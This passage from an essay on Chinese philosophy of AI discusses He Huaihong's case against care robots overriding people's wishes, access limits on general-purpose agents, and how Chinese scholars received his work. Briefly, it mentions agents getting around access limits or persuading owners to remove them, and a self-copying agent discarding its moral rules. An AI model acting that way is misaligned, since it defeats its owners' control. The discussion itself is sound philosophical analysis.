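Ho thinks a much weaker relation of this kind holds among people in general, even strangers. If someone drops an armful of books outside a library and everybody walks past, he will resent it, because people expect a little goodwill from one another. That expectation gives them a reason to show goodwill, which can justify minor interference, such as insisting on carrying a stranger's suitcase. A robot without feelings or intentions has no goodwill to show, so it lacks this reason. If a man weeping on a park bench tells a passing woman to go away,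 she may gently keep trying to comfort him. A robot in her place should stop and leave, though it may contact his family or a helpline.

Ho concludes that robots should leave the factory unable to override people's wishes for their own good, and that owners should decide whether to switch this ability on. The case for this limit does not depend on superintelligence, and giving robots better values would not remove the need for it, because even a robot that always behaved perfectly would not be a participant in the relation.

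This is a weak reason, as Ho admits, and others can outweigh it. Saving a life may justify interference by a robot as well. His treatment of care robots is also too hasty. He suggests that whoever buys a robot for a special purpose has tacitly accepted its interference for that purpose. But nursing home residents live with a robot that the home bought, and the father lives with one that his son bought. The father should decide. If he tells the robot one morning to hide the baijiu after his first glass, it is following his own rule when it does so that evening.

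Ho also opposes making robots that are persons, with desires, self-awareness and plans of their own, because such robots would deserve the same rights as humans and it would be wrong to force them to do the work they were made for. This is also a limit on machines' capabilities, based on what people would owe the machines.

### Limits on general-purpose agents

When Du proposed restricting the uses of AI in 2016, most AI programs were already limited in this way. A program that played Go, for example, could do nothing else. People now use general-purpose agents, which can search for information, write programs, fill in forms and send messages to achieve a goal given in ordinary language. The same agent can plan a holiday and do a shop's accounts.

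A ban on generality would come too late for these agents. Companies would have to withdraw products that many people rely on, and nobody can recall the models that developers have already released for download. A narrow product may also run on a general model. A cooking assistant, for example, may be a general model instructed to talk only about food. That restriction works only as long as the model follows the instruction, so it is closer to an instilled value than to a limit on what the machine can do.

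People can still restrict what an agent can access. A shop can let it read invoices but give it no means of paying them, and the old man's robot can order his groceries without the password to his savings. These limits work whatever values the agent has, as long as it cannot get around them or persuade someone to remove them. They also make the agent less useful, so its owner will be tempted to hand over the password to save himself the trouble of paying the bills.

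## He's later writing and the essay's reception

In March 2020 the Citic Press Group published a Chinese book in which 17 philosophers and scientists discuss AI. The third chapter is He Huaihong's 回到轴心时代思考人工智能, roughly "Returning to the Axial Age to Think about Artificial Intelligence". According to the Berggruen Institute's press release *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the book grew out of dialogues that its China Center had organized since late 2017. One question for the participants was what ethical framework, if any, should regulate relations between humans and machines, which is also the subject of He's earlier essay. The chapter's argument is unconfirmed, but its title suggests that he looked to the Axial Age for guidance.

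### The Axial Age

In a 1949 book, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave the name "Axial Age" to the period from about 800 to 200 BC, when thinkers in China, India and the eastern Mediterranean began to question inherited beliefs and customs. Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and Socrates all belong to it. Jaspers presented the period as the turning point of world history. A French orientalist had noticed early in the nineteenth century that these changes happened at about the same time.

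That book appeared in Chinese in 1989 and provoked a lively debate, as Yves Vendé recounts in *轴心时代、中国与超越的意义* ("The Axial Age, China and the Meaning of Transcendence"). Vendé thinks the concept matters because it affirms that people everywhere can achieve transcendence, roughly, looking beyond the world they were born into. But Jaspers was a Western writer, and Vendé warns that those who apply his concept to China may read foreign ideas into Chinese tradition.

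He Huaihong had long been interested in religion. The Berggruen Institute's profile mentions his book *道德·上帝与人* (*Morality, God and Man*) and the importance he attaches to the relation between religious belief and modern society. Two themes in his other work, self-control and his minimal morality, also suggest a connection to the Axial Age, though this is an inference. On self-control, Confucius taught that goodness requires mastering oneself, and the Buddha traced suffering to craving. On minimal morality, Buddhist precepts and the Ten Commandments both forbid killing and stealing, though neither borrowed from the other, which is some evidence that people with very different beliefs could accept the same short list of prohibitions.

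The period is a worse guide to whom those prohibitions protect. Aristotle belongs to the Axial Age too, and he defended slavery.

The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic that took shape late in the period, contains a story about machines. A disciple of Confucius meets an old gardener carrying water to his vegetables in a jar, and recommends a well-sweep, a counterweighted pole that would let him water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it, because he has heard that people who use machines end up with machine hearts (机心). It is unconfirmed whether He Huaihong discusses the story, but the gardener's worry that a tool can change its user for the worse is much like his own.

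However, a well-sweep makes no decisions. The gardener might have good advice for the son who checks on his father through an app, but he could hardly say whether the father's robot should be allowed to hide the baijiu. Ancient wisdom seems most useful for people's relations with things and with each other, and least useful where a machine acts by itself.

Other people now talk about a new Axial Age. *Noema VII* (2026), the fall issue of the Berggruen Institute's magazine, explores the possibility that AI, genetic engineering and synthetic biology are reviving basic questions about human origins and destiny as trust in inherited faiths dwindles. There is no sign that the issue draws on He's chapter. Someone who announces a new Axial Age suspects that the old teachers' answers are no longer enough. He's title fits better with a return to the original Axial Age, in the expectation that those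 teachers will be useful.

### The Chinese book and its English edition

Several of He's fellow contributors also considered how people should relate to things. Yao Zhongqiu's title, 人工智能，吾与也, roughly means "Artificial Intelligence Is My Companion". It echoes a famous line by the Confucian Zhang Zai, who called all people his siblings and all things his companions. Zeng Yi wrote about building a harmonious society of humans and AI. Zhao Tingyang called unlimited technological advance a gamble that people perhaps should not trust, which resembles He's 2021 complaint about endless progress in a single direction.

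The scientists in the dialogues had more immediate concerns. At a workshop in the series, held one March at Peking University with sixteen speakers, scientists considered formulating digital ethics the most urgent issue. *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, the Berggruen Institute's report on the workshop, treats it as a fact that AI could not yet threaten human existence, but expects the boundary between machine and human to blur as AI becomes part of daily life. Whether He spoke at the workshop is unconfirmed.

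Springer's 2021 English edition omits He's chapter. *New Book*, a notice on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, lists an introduction and nine chapters, eight by contributors to the Chinese book, including Zhao, and one by the American philosopher Roger Ames. Eight other contributors are also missing, among them Zeng Yi and Chen Xiaoping, and the institute had planned from the start to translate only part of the book, so the omission is no judgment on He in particular. The English edition is free to download, so readers without Chinese can easily find Zhao's views on technological progress, but not He's views on AI and the Axial Age.

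### After 2020

He Huaihong reportedly published a book called 人类还有未来吗 (*Does Humanity Still Have a Future?*) in 2020. Its contents are unconfirmed, and so is anything he has said about AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The 2021 essay on human nature is therefore the best available evidence of how his thinking developed.

He kept his interest in limits. His contrast in the later essay between controlling things and controlling oneself also continues the first of his three relations, although he now connects it with a human fault rather than with the nature of machines. It is unclear whether he dropped the human-machine relation as a separate category or had no use for it in an essay on another subject.

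His emphasis on self-control may suit chatbots better than he could have known in 2021. A man who lets a chatbot write to his grieving sister still controls the machine, but he has avoided an effort that he perhaps owed her. Only a restriction that stopped the chatbot from writing letters for anybody would prevent this.

### Who has answered the essay

There is no confirmed reply to "人物、人际与人机关系", or even a passing citation of it. JeeLoo Liu's paper on Confucian robots, which came out in Chinese translation in 2018, received more attention. Hou describes two Chinese critics who had answered it by 2020, Fang Xudong and Wu Tongli. Wu objected that trolley problems are too simple, since a self-driving car might have reason to put a pregnant pedestrian's safety before its passenger's. Wu also accused Liu of turning Confucian virtues, which require people to respond to their particular community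 and situation, into a fixed set of rules.

Hou's survey has a section on relations between AI and humans but does not mention He Huaihong, even in its references. However, that section is about scholars of Chinese thought, and He is better known for general ethics. Hou also says that the survey is selective. The omission shows that Hou, a careful reader of the field, did not consider the essay essential, but it does not show that nobody read it.

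Many other writers took up the question in He's title. Han Min and Zhao Haiming argued in 2020 that if a strong AI ever emerged, humans would relate to it as one subject to another, no longer as a subject to an object. Zhu Cheng, writing the same year, started from the doctrine that all things form one body. Zhu described AI as both an extension of the human will, because people made it by imitating themselves, and an object that people confront in the world. Zhu concluded that people should stress their unity with it. This view would place AI among both persons and things. Hou does not describe either paper as a response to He.

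A 2019 review by Xie, Chen and Yang comes closer to He's wording. It calls for research into human-thing, human-machine and interpersonal relations, along with the environment. These are He's three relations, but the review does not name him. Xie, Chen and Yang may have taken the list from his essay or arrived at it independently, since the words are ordinary and anyone who writes about 人机 (human and machine) in Chinese will soon think of 人际 (between people).

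Their list of references does not settle the matter, because they analyzed 298 articles published between 1997 and 2018 but printed only 36 "main references". One of these is an article by Li Lun from the May 2018 issue of *探索与争鸣*, the journal in which He's essay reportedly appeared, so they did use the journal. They submitted their review in January 2019, when an essay from 2018 would still have been new.

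Xie and colleagues use the three relations in a way He Huaihong might have liked. They want ethical research to stay ahead of technology, and say that humanities scholars would begin it while the basic science is under way, whereas scientists and entrepreneurs would wait until a product is in use. They also think research on the human-machine relation should cover how society works as well as how individuals get on with robots. They conclude, without citing He, that people should develop weak AI vigorously but restrict strong AI, which is a broad kind of capability limit.

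The essay seems to have drawn little response. This finding is provisional because it rests on only two surveys from a large literature, and a full search of Chinese citations could overturn it.

### Bing Song on Chinese calm

Bing Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center and edited the book that contains He's chapter. Her essay gives three reasons why there has been less panic in China. It mentions none of the book's contributors, so He's absence means little.

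The first is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put human beings at the top of the universe. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, and Song suggests that AI could be just another kind of super-being. The second is a readiness to accept change, which she traces to the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*. The third is the importance all three traditions place on self-cultivation. On this view, humans may themselves be the main problem, and they will not create morally sound AI unless they become more reflective and responsible.

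He Huaihong's position in 2021 is very close to the third reason, but he did not find it reassuring. It is hard to see why anyone would, since the prospects for safe AI are poor if it has to wait until people are wise. His minimal morality requires less, because people can obey a prohibition without first becoming wise.

The other two reasons give no more cause for calm, because the traditions they draw on can evidently support alarm as well. Someone who accepts change can still guard against its dangers, for example by building a dike against a river that may change course. Song notes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for nature may require people to guide and sometimes suppress it, as many philosophers in China have advocated. She also reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for old people threaten the family duties on which Confucianism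 rests.

Her essay also contains a simpler explanation. She writes that many Chinese philosophers do not believe machine intelligence will exceed that of humans. This is a forecast about technology, and anyone who accepted it would be fairly calm about superintelligence, even without having read the *I Ching*. The forecast has become much harder to defend as machines have improved.

### Han Shuifa on changing human nature

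Han Shuifa disagrees with He more sharply but never names him. That omission is also weak evidence about the essay's reception, because Han's 2019 article hardly cites any Chinese authors. In 2021 He Huaihong asked whether humans can keep perfecting themselves without limit, but Han had already argued that they must go on changing or face elimination.

Han asks readers to imagine that the first modern humans had worried about change as people do now. Some would have opposed cooking, because it would alter their bodies and make a few of them cleverer than the rest. Others would have opposed clothes, which let people live in places too cold for a naked body. If they had won, there would be no civilization to defend today. Han argues that people who are proud of their civilization have therefore already approved of the kind of change they now fear.

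The story is a good answer to anyone who opposes all change. It is less helpful in deciding about a particular change, because the people who tell it descend from those for whom cooking turned out well. Also, nobody had to decide about cooking for the whole species at once.

Han writes that if a device in the brain could store and exchange memories, one body might have several identities in turn, or several people might share one, and nobody would know whom to hold responsible for a crime. Gene editing and implants could also make the strong stronger. Han would give everyone access to the technology rather than forbid it, since even the most primitive tools created inequality.

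Han's confidence about AI rests on his claim that all its progress so far has come from human creativity. He reasons that if people stopped developing, AI would stop too and pose no threat. This argument holds only as long as people do the improving. Han himself says that an artificial agent able to copy itself could surely upgrade the programs people had given it, and might discard the moral rules among them. People fear this kind of machine, which would no longer need its makers to keep developing.

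Han's challenge to He is stronger on human nature. If implants can change what people want and how well they restrain themselves, human nature is no longer a fixed boundary, and He needs a reason for staying within it. He could reply that the basic prohibitions would still protect people with brain implants, who can be murdered or cheated like anyone else, but this reply would not settle whether people should get the implants.
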